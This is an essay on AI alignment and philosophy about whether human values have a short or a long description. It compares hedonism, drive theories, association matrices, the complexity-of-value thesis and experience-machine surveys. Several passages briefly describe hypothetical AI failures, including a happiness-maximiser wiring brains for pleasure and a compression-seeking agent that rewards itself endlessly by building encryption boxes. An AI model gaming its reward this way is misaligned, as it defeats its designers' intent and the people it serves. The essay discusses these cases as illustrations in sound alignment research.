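# How complex are human values? From a single desire or a few drives to a matrix of concepts and rewards

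## What it means for human values to be simple or complex

Researchers on artificial intelligence often use "human values" broadly, to mean whatever determines how good or bad people take different outcomes to be. Theories disagree about what those values consist of and how long a full description of them would be. On some accounts it would be very short, because everything a person wants comes down to pleasure, or to staying alive and having children. On others it would be very long, because the person values each of their concepts separately as good or bad. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to build a *value learner*, a machine that infers what people value and acts on it. It is also much older than such machines. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, has had defenders since Epicurus.

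In *Literature Review* (2019), Turchin and Denkenberger collected what 22 authors had written about human values up to the start of that year. Nearly all 22 were researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping very capable AI from doing great harm. Turchin and Denkenberger sorted the theories first by how complex their descriptions of values are. At the simple end are theories that people have a single desire (to maximise pleasure), only two drives (survival and reproduction), or nine basic emotions. At the complex end is the theory that human values are a matrix of associations between all concepts and rewards. This *association matrix* is like a table with a row for every concept a person has, a column for every basic kind of reward, and a number in each cell for the strength of the link. A second axis runs from "internalist" theories, in which values exist hidden in the brain,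 to "behaviourist" theories, in which values appear only in behaviour such as choice or approval. They treat neither axis as strict.

The first axis measures the complexity of the description of the values, not of the theory. These can easily differ. The matrix theory takes one sentence to state, but the filled-in matrix of one actual person might take years to write down. A correct account of what pleasure is in a brain might be long and difficult, yet once somebody had it, the values of a pure pleasure-seeker would need only one more line. Whether that account counts as part of the values or as background science is a choice, and it greatly affects how complex the values seem. The nine emotions are harder to place. A list of nine names is short, but it leaves out what frightens a particular person or makes her proud, and a theorist who counts those triggers as part of her values holds a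 view close to the matrix theory.

Two of the positions that Turchin and Denkenberger report are hard to place on a line from simple to complex. One is from Gordon Worley, who has written on how to state the alignment problem formally. He told them that values arise from self-aware experience, and that they therefore have "a simple, universal structure" and are also "rich with detail in their content". This puts the structure of values at the simple end of the line and their content at the complex end.

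Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people value), conjectures that there is a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality that gives "human values" a definite meaning once the humans are specified. She argues that the concept of values is part of the concept of intelligence, so if intelligence is a natural concept, values are too. The general concept is also unlikely to be intricate and peculiar to our species, since it is easy to imagine aliens with their own alignment problem. She does not expect the concept to be perfectly sharp. The sun's centre of mass isn't either, because it depends on exactly which particles count as part of the sun, but astrophysicists can still use it. Such a theory would be short, but nobody could use it to work out whether people enjoy music without adding a description of the people, which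 would contain most of the information.

### Rewards, values and utilities

A *valuation* here is how good or bad a person takes an outcome to be, whether or not they have ever faced it. A *basic reward* is something, such as sweetness or pain, that feels good or bad, or reinforces behaviour, without the person first having learned it as a means to something else. A *drive* is an inborn tendency to bring some bodily or social condition to a preferred state, as hunger does with food and attachment does with closeness to certain people. A *learned value* is a valuation acquired through experience, reasoning or culture. Some learned values are only *instrumental*, meaning that the person holds them because the thing valued leads to something else, and would drop them if it stopped doing so. Others no longer depend on whatever first taught them, and Kaj Sotala, one of the researchers in the 2019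 overview, bases his definition of human values on these.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates it with roughly this example. Someone asks why it is good to help people in need, and you answer that it is good for their needs to be met. Asked why that is good, you might say that it brings them pleasure. Asked again, you may only be able to say that it just is. Whatever comes at the end of such a chain has intrinsic value, and the earlier links get their value from it. This resembles the difference between a basic reward and an instrumental value, but intrinsic value concerns what is worth valuing, while whether something is a basic reward depends on what moves a particular creature. Humiliating a rival might be a basic reward for somebody even if nobody thinks it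 is good.

Utility functions, value functions and reward functions, which come from economics and computer science, are also distinct, though writers on AI often conflate them. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists value functions and reward functions among the "equivalents" of utility functions, which is reasonable in a paper about formal objectives in general. Turchin and Denkenberger complain that Stuart Armstrong, who has written at length about inferring values from behaviour, seems to use "human values" and "human reward function" interchangeably. If complexity is measured by length of description, the choice of function can change the answer from one line to a thousand.

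A *reward function* is the rule that assigns immediate reward to each state or event. A *value function* is the estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a state. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward in the present state s, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, E stands for the expected (probability-weighted average) amount, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take a maze of 1,000 squares with one exit. The reward function is a single rule: 1 at the exit, which ends the run, and 0 everywhere else. With γ at 0.9, and a walker who always takes the shortest route, a square ten steps from the exit has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and a square twenty steps away has about 0.12. Written out in full, the value function is a list of 1,000 numbers. Yet anyone with the map, the reward rule and γ can compute all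 of them.

Part of the disagreement about human values arises because some theorists look at the reward function and see something short, while others look at the value function and see an enormous list, with separate entries for the office, the bus stop and the smell of a particular kitchen. Both can be right about the same person. The long list is less complex than it looks, but only if one has the map and the person really has computed her estimates from it. For a human being, the map is the whole world she lives in, and few people's feelings about places and things come from a correct calculation.

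A *utility function* assigns a number to each whole outcome. Someone who maximises expected utility picks the action a for which the sum of p(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o is largest, where p(o | a) is the probability of o if she does a. Kosoy appeals to theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, which show that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules chooses as if she had such a function. The theorems don't limit how long the function's description can be. U might simply count paperclips, or it might be a lookup table with a separate entry for every possible history of the world. Human preferences break the consistency rules, as Kosoy grants, so it is unclear in what sense a person has a U at all. This problem is separate from the question of how long a description of U would be.

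### Three ways to measure complexity

The crudest measure of complexity is the number of basic items in a theory: one for pleasure, two for survival and reproduction, nine for the emotions. This number is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how the theorist divides things up. "Survival" could be one item, or it could be five (hunger, thirst, warmth, pain and fear of heights), and there is no way to tell from the count which is right.

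The number of free parameters is a better guide. These are the numbers that must still be set for each person once the general form of the theory is stated. As an invented example, suppose a theorist believes that people have seven drives and value an outcome by the weighted sum of how well it satisfies each one. Then seven weights describe how one person differs from another. Suppose a second theorist believes in the same seven basic rewards but thinks that people attach them separately to each of 10,000 concepts. She needs a table of 10,000 rows and 7 columns, or 70,000 entries, for each person.

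Now suppose the learner already has a model of the world in which every concept has a position given by 300 coordinates, so that "hospital" lies near "clinic" and "nurse" and far from "picnic". Suppose also that a *linear map* is enough to get from positions to rewards. The learner can then find the link between "hospital" and fear, for example, by multiplying each of the 300 coordinates by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Each of the seven rewards needs its own 300 weights, so the learner needs only 2,100 weights to regenerate the whole table of 70,000 numbers.

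| What someone must write down | Numbers needed (invented example) |
|---|---|
| One weight for each of 7 drives | 7 |
| A full table, 10,000 concepts by 7 rewards | 70,000 |
| A linear map, for a learner that already has 300 coordinates per concept | 2,100 |
| The same map together with all the coordinates, for a learner that has none | 3,002,100 |

The last row is there because someone or something has to supply the map's three million coordinates. For a learner that starts from nothing, sending the table would take less information. The map saves information only when the learner already has the coordinates for other reasons, for instance because it needed them to understand speech.

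This example depends almost entirely on the assumption that a linear map is enough. If the table's 70,000 entries were arbitrary numbers unrelated to the coordinates, the best linear map would capture only about 3 percent of the variation in each column, since 300 weights can fit only about 300 of 10,000 independent values. So it is an empirical claim that a person's likes and dislikes follow the dimensions along which a learner has organised its concepts, and it could be true of food but not of music. Combining the seven rewards into a single valuation also requires seven weights. If those never changed, one could merge the two steps, and 300 numbers would replace the 2,107. But hunger and loneliness rise and fall during the day, so a theory has to keep the rewards separate to explain why the same meal is worth more at eight o'clock than at three.

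Parameter counts can overstate or understate how much information something contains. A table of 70,000 zeros has 70,000 parameters but almost no information, while a single parameter with a million meaningful decimal places has a great deal. *Description length*, also called *Kolmogorov complexity*, avoids this problem. It is the length of the shortest program or text that fully specifies an object x, and is written K(x). The table of zeros has a tiny K because a one-line program prints it. K(x) depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the values differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute K(x) in general. A short description shows that something is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex.

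Conditional complexity matters most for machines. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. In the invented example, y is the learner's world model, and the conditional length falls from 70,000 numbers to 2,100, while the unconditional length stays the same because the person has not changed.

Learners now start with much more knowledge of the world, though. In 2019, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether anyone would ever get AI to understand human values. The dominant approach then was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error in a simulation. Such a system starts with no concept of a hospital. A present-day language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about hospitals, including how people feel when they visit them. K(values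 | world model) may therefore be far smaller for a language model than for the reinforcement learning systems of 2019. But the 2,100 weights still have to come from somewhere, and if a learner represents what people fear, fake and pretend to want as well as what they value, something must determine which of these it acts on.

### The thesis that values are complex

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, made the best-known claim about the length of the description. His paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) replied to people who proposed simple designs that they said would make a superintelligent machine safe. He thought the problem could be solved, but not simply, and recommended that the machine learn and inherit human values in detail.

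A fuller statement is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page on a website of explanations about AI alignment, which Yudkowsky and others last revised in April 2016. It describes a programmer who must write an AI that will do the right things, but who may not let the AI look at humans again or take their advice once it is finished. The thesis is that the AI's preferences would then have to contain a large amount of data for it to do acceptably right things. This goes beyond the *orthogonality thesis*, which is only that a highly capable AI could have any goal, including a silly one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality leaves open the possibility that the right goal is as easy to write down as the silly one, which the complexity thesis denies.

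To make it plausible that human values are complex, Yudkowsky uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the list from pages 87 and 88 of a 1973 book. It includes life, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation. The list has 18 entries if we count the groups separated by semicolons, and nearly 40 if we count each term.

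Arbital presents the list as a set of things that many cultures and people seem to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it more narrowly, as one philosopher's unusually comprehensive proposal about what has intrinsic value. The answer of almost any philosopher who has addressed the question appears somewhere on it. It has no separate entry for the love of God, which Frankena counted under love and knowledge, or for wild nature, which has found more defenders lately. The list is therefore good evidence of the range of things that thoughtful people have called good, but it is not a survey and does not measure how many independent components one person's psychology has. For example, a hedonist can accept that people pursue all 18 things on the list and still believe that they do so for pleasure.

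Yudkowsky's reply to that hedonist can be applied to the claim that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. A little more freedom often does make someone a little happier, so an AI whose only goal was happiness might well promote freedom if it had only weak means. With strong means, it would look for the option that produces the most happiness, which is probably a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. If you see that outcome as a terrible loss, you don't value freedom only for the happiness it brings. The same test works on many other pairs from the list. Readers can use it to learn something about what they value, but someone who feels no loss at the thought of those happy brains has not made a logical error.

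The thesis divides into several claims, two of which bear on length. (Another, *fragility*, is that a slightly wrong description loses most of the value.) The first, *intrinsic complexity*, is that what we want from an AI consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI tries to find out what its programmers mean by worthwhile happiness, and each of their answers contains something it could not have derived from the earlier ones. The AI first proposes a universe tiled with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a human in a perfect simulation. The programmers reply that apparent relationships ought to be real ones, and the AI then asks what makes a relationship good.

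He contrasts this with knowledge of facts. The same few principles apply to tasks as seemingly different as finding fruit trees and working out the motions of the planets: prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection tuned human brains for problems like finding fruit trees, and the ability to discover general relativity was a by-product. If values have no similar set of shared principles, then good behaviour on three kinds of problem doesn't assure good behaviour on a fourth.

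Yudkowsky calls his dialogue with the AI a very bad example that may still give an important intuition. It is a bad example because he chose the AI's proposals so that each would fail in a new way. A learner that began with a decent model of people would not propose the tiled algorithms and might not propose the wire. The number of corrections measures the gap between what the listener already knows and what the speaker wants. It is therefore a conditional length, and the listener in this dialogue knows almost nothing.

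### How much the counting argument proves

The second claim, *incompressibility*, is that attempts to reduce all these facts to an elegant principle will fail. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce them to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce them to the compression of sensory information. Yudkowsky regards Schmidhuber's attempt as a cautionary tale. Because there are too many such proposals to refute one by one, he gives a general reason to expect them to fail. Most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress, however clever the method, and he says fewer than 1 in 1,024 will compress to 990 bytes.

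That figure is true but far too weak. A 1,000-byte string has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings. Compressing one to 990 bytes requires a program of at most 7,920 bits that prints it. There are 2⁷⁹²¹ − 1 bit strings of that length or shorter, and each can print at most one result. These programs can therefore print fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁹ of the 1,000-byte strings, or about one in 600 billion trillion. The number 1,024 is 2¹⁰, which suggests that the calculation used a saving of ten bits instead of ten bytes, or eighty bits.

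The correction makes the arithmetic much stronger but barely strengthens the argument. The count applies to strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely, and few things that people want to describe are produced that way. A common compression program will shrink a long English text to less than half its size, and a few lines of code will print a million digits of π, even though the digits pass every ordinary test for randomness. If human values had been picked at random from all possible specifications, there would be almost no chance that a simple principle captured them. But they came from evolution, upbringing and culture, and processes like these repeat themselves and reuse parts. One would need to find out whether they leave much pattern in the result.

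A second gap is that an incompressible string need not be long. If the exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes and nobody could shorten it, it would still fit on a page. Yudkowsky uses the 1,000 bytes as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. The idea that the specification is long has to rest on the claim of intrinsic complexity. The counting argument adds only that, if the specification is long, we should not count on a trick to shorten it.

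In a weaker form the argument survives. The brain holds a great deal of data, and much of it has some bearing on what its owner wants. Someone who announces that all this amounts to one short rule is making a specific and surprising claim, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence. A wiki page, *complexity of value*, adds a reason from evolution: an animal can come to want many things for their own sake because wanting them once helped its ancestors to reproduce, and nothing in that process would make the wants reducible to each other or to any one thing. On the LWPLACEHOLDER

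LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* uses survival as its example, which explains a great many human choices but not all of human life.

But some of the complexity in a brain has nothing to do with values. Someone may have a tic or get hooked easily on slot machines, but she would not want an AI to preserve either trait. On reflection she might disown much more, and the values that remained might have a short description. The *complexity of value* page allows for a version of this view, in which it is coherent to hold that only some values matter morally and that those form a tractable subset. It is just as coherent to hold that values would stay complex, because many desires survive reflection. A person who loves her children does not wish to stop after thinking it over. People who begin with a taste for simple principles may also end up with simpler values than people who begin by distrusting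 such principles. So a claim about complexity needs to specify whether it concerns the values a person has now or the ones she would keep on reflection.

### Descriptions that point at people

Readers often miss that Yudkowsky's thesis only denies that there is a simple "non-meta" solution. When asked in the comments on Arbital what "meta" meant, he gave as examples an AI that notices ambiguities and asks about them as it learns values from labelled data, one that models human minds and does what people mean, and his own proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Each of these instructions refers the AI to human beings instead of listing what they value. Such an instruction might be short even if the values are complex, just as "whatever is in the red notebook" is short however much the notebook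 contains. According to a companion page on Arbital, nobody yet has a simple instruction of this kind that works.

Without the exemption, and some allowance for practicality, the thesis might be false. Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on a program's running time. Yudkowsky considers a tiny program, a machine with perhaps 100 internal states, that replays entire evolutionary histories and discards a hundred billion intelligent species until it reaches one like ours. If such a program exists, then human values have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the discovery would help nobody, since no computer could run the program and the discarded species would really have suffered. He therefore limits the thesis to workable and acceptable methods, claiming that there is no reliable and usable way to state an AI's goals directly and briefly and still get enough of what we value.

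In these terms, Yudkowsky and Kosoy disagree less than their positions on the line from simple to complex suggest. Kosoy's simple theory takes humans as an input, which makes it an indirect description, and Yudkowsky exempts indirect descriptions from his claim that values are complex. They could still disagree about whether K(values | humans) is small, meaning whether there is a short, usable rule for getting from a person to what that person values.

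### Mara's evening

An example helps in comparing the theories. Mara has a free evening and can do only one of three things. She is hungry and can cook and eat a proper dinner. She can skip dinner and visit a friend in hospital who would be glad of the company. Or she can take a drug that gives her several hours of intense pleasure and nothing else. The drug does her no harm and leaves no craving, but it does not feed her, and she will spend the hours alone and learn nothing from them. She has never taken it, but she believes this description.

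A theory of Mara's values has to assign a value to each option, including the one she has never tried. If she values only pleasure, the theorist needs a single quantity for each evening and a way to measure it. If she has seven drives, he needs the weight of each drive and an estimate of how far dinner, the visit and the drug would satisfy it. If her values are an association matrix, he needs to know what "hospital", "friend" and "drug" have come to mean to her, and whether she once spent a bad winter in hospital herself.

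## Theories with a single basic desire

Psychological hedonism is the theory that people want only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake, and want everything else as a means to them. Bentham opened *Morals and Legislation* with the claim that pain and pleasure are mankind's two "sovereign masters" and govern everything we do, say and think. Henry Sidgwick called the doctrine Psychological Hedonism in his *Methods of Ethics* and defined it as the view that pleasures and pains, "actual or prospective", always determine what we choose.

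Bentham's version is too strong, because people don't always do what they decide to do, and they sometimes misjudge what they will enjoy, as when someone steps under a shower she expects to be warm and it scalds her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* therefore concentrates on the more modest claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us. In a much weaker version, a wish for pleasure often has some influence on behaviour. This version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as generally uncontroversial, allows any number of other desires, so it doesn't make values simple.

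The modest version is easy to write as a formula. Let pₜ be the pleasure that Mara feels in hour t of an outcome o, and dₜ the displeasure. Then

U(o) = Σₜ (pₜ − dₜ),

and she is most strongly drawn to the action for which she expects the highest U. Nothing else about the outcome matters. Her friend's pleasure counts only to the extent that it pleases Mara.

We can score her three options with invented numbers. Suppose she rates each hour from six o'clock to midnight on a scale up to 10, and hunger takes 2 points off any hour in which she notices it. If she takes the drug, she rates the first four hours at 9 points each and is hungry for the last two.

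| Option | Pleasure | Displeasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and eat dinner | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Visit the friend in hospital | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Take the drug | 36 | 4 | 32 |

The drug scores much higher than the hospital visit. If Mara visits the hospital anyway, a hedonist has to find at least 28 more points from sources the table leaves out, such as the pleasure she expects from remembering the visit or the guilt she expects if she stays away.

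The formula is short because a hedonist treats her predictions of how much pleasure each thing would give her as factual beliefs about the world and her nervous system, like the map of the maze, rather than as part of her values.

But the formula works only if pleasure is one kind of thing that comes in amounts, and philosophers disagree about that. Fred Feldman describes a man on a beach who enjoys both the smell of the sea air and the warmth of the sun on his skin, two sensations that feel nothing alike. Philosophers who think all pleasures share a common feeling reply that each combines its own sensation with the same pleasantness. Chris Heathwood holds instead that a sensory pleasure is a sensation that a person wants to be having while she has it. His view makes it hard to explain wants by pleasure, because we would need to know which sensations Mara wants before we could say what pleases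 her, and there might be very many of them.

### Fitness, status and compression

Turchin and Denkenberger mention a theory that, as far as they knew, no researcher had yet proposed, in which all human values derive from evolutionary fitness, or roughly success in leaving descendants. It could explain why people want to survive, have sex, gain status and explore. But a desire that evolved because it increased fitness need not be a desire for fitness. People use contraception, and few men are eager to donate sperm, although it is an easy way to have more children. If Mara wanted only descendants, she would be nearly indifferent between her three evenings, slightly preferring dinner because it keeps her healthy.

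The economist Robin Hanson has argued that most of the values people profess are rationalisations. They hide people's main motive, which is to raise their social status, and which people typically fail to recognise in themselves. Someone who says he wants to save the world may really want the status that comes with saving it. On this account, Mara will visit her friend if other people are likely to hear about it. Status would be her main motive but not her only one, and it does little to explain why she eats when she is alone.

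Schmidhuber proposes that the single desire is to compress experience. In his theory, an observer finds something interesting while she is learning to describe it more briefly, and her reward is the number of bits she has just saved. She gets no reward from a blank wall, which she can already describe in a few words, or from television static, which she can't learn to describe more briefly. The theory is an attractive account of curiosity and perhaps of some music. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with only this desire could keep rewarding itself forever by building boxes that encrypt simple messages and later release the keys. Each key would suddenly let the agent describe the encrypted text much more briefly.

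Supporters of single-desire theories often argue that one desire can explain every motive, and that the simplest explanation is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who thinks we pursue only survival, only self-improvement, or only a life of integrity could make the same argument. It therefore can't be a reason to prefer pleasure to the others.

### Butler's objection and the search for other means

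Bishop Joseph Butler attacked hedonism in sermons he published in 1729. He noted that people want esteem and knowledge and want others to love them, and David Hume later added hunger, vengeance and the wish for another person's happiness. *Butler's Stone* (Tilley 2018) examines Butler's best-known argument. Butler says that without an appetite for food, nobody would enjoy eating it more than swallowing a stone, so the pleasure depends on a prior desire for something other than pleasure.

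The usual reply distinguishes basic desires from non-basic ones. A desire is basic if the person has it independently of what she thinks it will lead to. The hedonist grants that Mara wants dinner, and even that she wouldn't enjoy it otherwise, but says this desire is non-basic because it depends on her expecting to enjoy dinner. That expectation can come before the desire, even though the pleasure itself comes after it. Sober (1992) argues similarly that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it.

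Lord Kames, a Scottish judge of the same century, tried to close this gap. He argued that I can't expect gratification from a kind deed until I want to do it, so the expectation can't be what produces the desire. This argument also fails. A student who hears that everyone in the choir loves it may expect to enjoy singing before she wants to sing, and start to want it for that reason. Tilley also rejects Kames's version, but he thinks Butler's original is still useful because it blocks one inference that leads many people to hedonism. The fact that something pleased Mara when she got it doesn't show that she wanted it for the pleasure.

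Hedonism survives Butler's objection, but its defence makes it hard to test. Suppose a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades. A hedonist can say that she expected a joyful afterlife, or half a second of pleasure at her own heroism. If he can always find such a story afterwards, no choice could count against the theory. To make it testable, he would have to estimate, before Mara chooses, how much pleasure she expects from each option, and give up the theory if she reliably picks the option with the lower estimate. Nobody has a good way of doing this, partly because it is hard to separate basic from non-basic desires in an experiment.

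Yudkowsky's search for other means, which Arbital applies to freedom and happiness, avoids some of this difficulty because the amount of pleasure in each outcome is stipulated. If U depends only on pleasure, Mara must value two outcomes with the same total equally, whatever else differs between them. Mara might say that she visits her friend for the pleasure of the company. If that were her only reason, she would prefer an actor who gave her slightly more pleasure. If she would still rather see her friend, the friend matters to her apart from the pleasure.

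The best reply for a hedonist is that freedom and friends have come with pleasure all her life, so the thought of losing them hurts her now, and she refuses the actor to escape that hurt. Sidgwick's word "actual" allows this, since present pain can motivate someone, just as future pain can. I think this may well be true of many people, but it greatly changes the theory.

Mara now chooses by how the idea of each outcome feels to her, rather than by how much pleasure the outcome contains. To predict her choices, a theorist would have to list which ideas please her and which hurt her, and that list would be very like an association matrix.

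### The experience machine

Robert Nozick put the same question as a choice about a whole life. In his 1974 thought experiment, neuropsychologists can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and presumed that nearly everyone would refuse. He thought we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and we want to be a certain sort of person, which a body floating in a tank is not.

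Critics answered that people may refuse for reasons other than a desire for reality. They may doubt that the machine would work, worry about the family they would leave behind, or prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave it. He divided them into three groups of 24. He told the first group nothing about their real lives, the second that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent of the first group chose reality, compared with 13 percent of the second and 50 percent of the third.

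De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as a further explanation. But his groups were small, and with 24 people, a result of 54 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Rowland (2017) also notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed scenario doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

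Dan Weijers tried to avoid this in 2014 with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, leaving aside everyone else. A small majority chose the machine, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's original version. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 16 percentage points of the difference to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

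But the machine in this story is much more fun than reality. Someone who valued both pleasure and reality could choose the machine for Boris because the extra pleasure outweighs the loss of contact with reality. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

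| Survey | What people had to consider | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in it, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in it, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already in it, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, machine far more enjoyable | 82 | 54.5% |
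| Rowland | Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers | A personal machine, far more enjoyable | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, but family and friends have plugged in elsewhere | 101 | 68% |

Rowland's result is the most damaging to hedonism. Someone who cared only about pleasure would be indifferent, and if everyone had been indifferent and ticked a box at random, about 40 people would have chosen reality. The form had no box for "it makes no difference", but people explained their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that. The result doesn't measure how much people care about reality, because even a very small preference would decide a choice between otherwise equal options. But a very small preference is enough to refute the claim that there is only one basic desire.

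The last two rows don't settle whether people care about their relationships as well as pleasure. A life in reality without family or friends would also be less pleasant, so hedonists would predict the same shift. They would find it harder to explain why 58 percent of people in the first of these two surveys refused a machine that promised vastly more enjoyment.

He can reply that these later surveys asked what would be best for somebody, which is a question about well-being, while psychological hedonism is a theory about motives. People might sincerely judge that reality is better for Boris even if only pleasure motivates them in their own lives. They might also be choosing whichever answer is more comfortable to think about. The surveys are strong evidence against the idea that people believe only pleasure matters, but weaker evidence against psychological hedonism.

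### Liking and wanting

Hedonists suppose that a creature wants something because it expects to like it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that they could change how much rats and mice wanted a food without changing how much they liked it. They judge liking by the animal's face. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. They judge wanting by how readily the animal goes after food and eats it.

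In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported destroying nearly all the nerve fibres that supply dopamine to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for reward, in rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet when sugar water reached their tongues, they licked their lips just as healthy rats do. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and others tested the opposite change in mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between nerve cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice did, but their faces showed no greater liking for it.

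Liking and desire seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe an emerging consensus that pleasure is a "gloss" that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. They place desire in the dopamine system.

If wanting can rise or collapse while liking stays the same, pleasure alone will sometimes fail to predict what an animal pursues. A hedonist can fairly answer that "wanting" in these experiments means a pull towards food and its cues rather than a considered desire, and that rodents can't tell us what they expect. But he then has to admit that something other than expected pleasure can move an animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Williams holds that the human brain has two motivational pathways, and he accepts hedonism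 for only one of them, not for the one that works through reflection.

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, distinguish liking, wanting and approving, and note that these can occur in eight combinations. Mara might crave the drug and enjoy it, but still disapprove of taking it. A theorist who gives the drug a single number has to decide whether that number represents how much she likes it, wants it or approves of it.

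### One scale does not mean one source

Mara still has to choose between three very different evenings, and good evidence suggests that her brain compares them on a common scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined data from 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked how much people valued different kinds of reward. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) analysed 206 studies and found that activity there and in the ventral striatum generally rose with value, for money as well as for basic rewards such as food. This held both when people faced a choice and when they received the outcome.

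Other regions behaved differently. In the anterior insula, for instance, some studies found that activity rose with value and others found that it fell, perhaps because the region responds to anything important, good or bad. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) found a pattern of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex that encoded value regardless of the type of item, but they also found nearby areas with separate patterns for food and for consumer goods. Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2020) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 36 people with epilepsy and could decode the value of items in several categories.

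Values could still be complex even if the brain compares them all on one scale. A supermarket prices everything in one currency, but nobody can work out the price of saffron from the price of soap. Similarly, a brain could store a separate valuation for each of 10,000 concepts and send whichever one it needed to the same few square centimetres of cortex. The imaging studies show where a total appears, but very little about how many separate facts go into it.

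A theorem about reward has a similar limitation. According to the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences fit this description. They consider preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories, and their five conditions are these:

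- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
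- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t.

Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step, and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, such that she always prefers the higher expected value of u, where

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and t·h is step t followed by history h.

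Ordinary goals can violate the conditions. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many fares as possible, provided that its average safety margin stays at zero or above. Plan A brings 1 fare with a margin of 0, plan B brings 10 fares with a margin of −1, and plan C brings no fares with a margin of +1. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the rule. Now suppose the firm must choose between two lotteries, a coin flip between A and C and a coin flip between B and C. The first averages half a fare, while the second averages 5 fares and a margin of 0, which the rule allows. The firm prefers the second lottery even though it prefers A to B, so it violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind.

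Wanting variety can cause trouble too. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the latest step. In one of them, the agent has to take a different action in each of two situations, but it doesn't matter which action she takes in which situation. Mara's case would be similar if she wanted whichever kind of evening she hadn't had the day before. Including yesterday's evening in the description of today's situation can fix this, but it makes the description longer.

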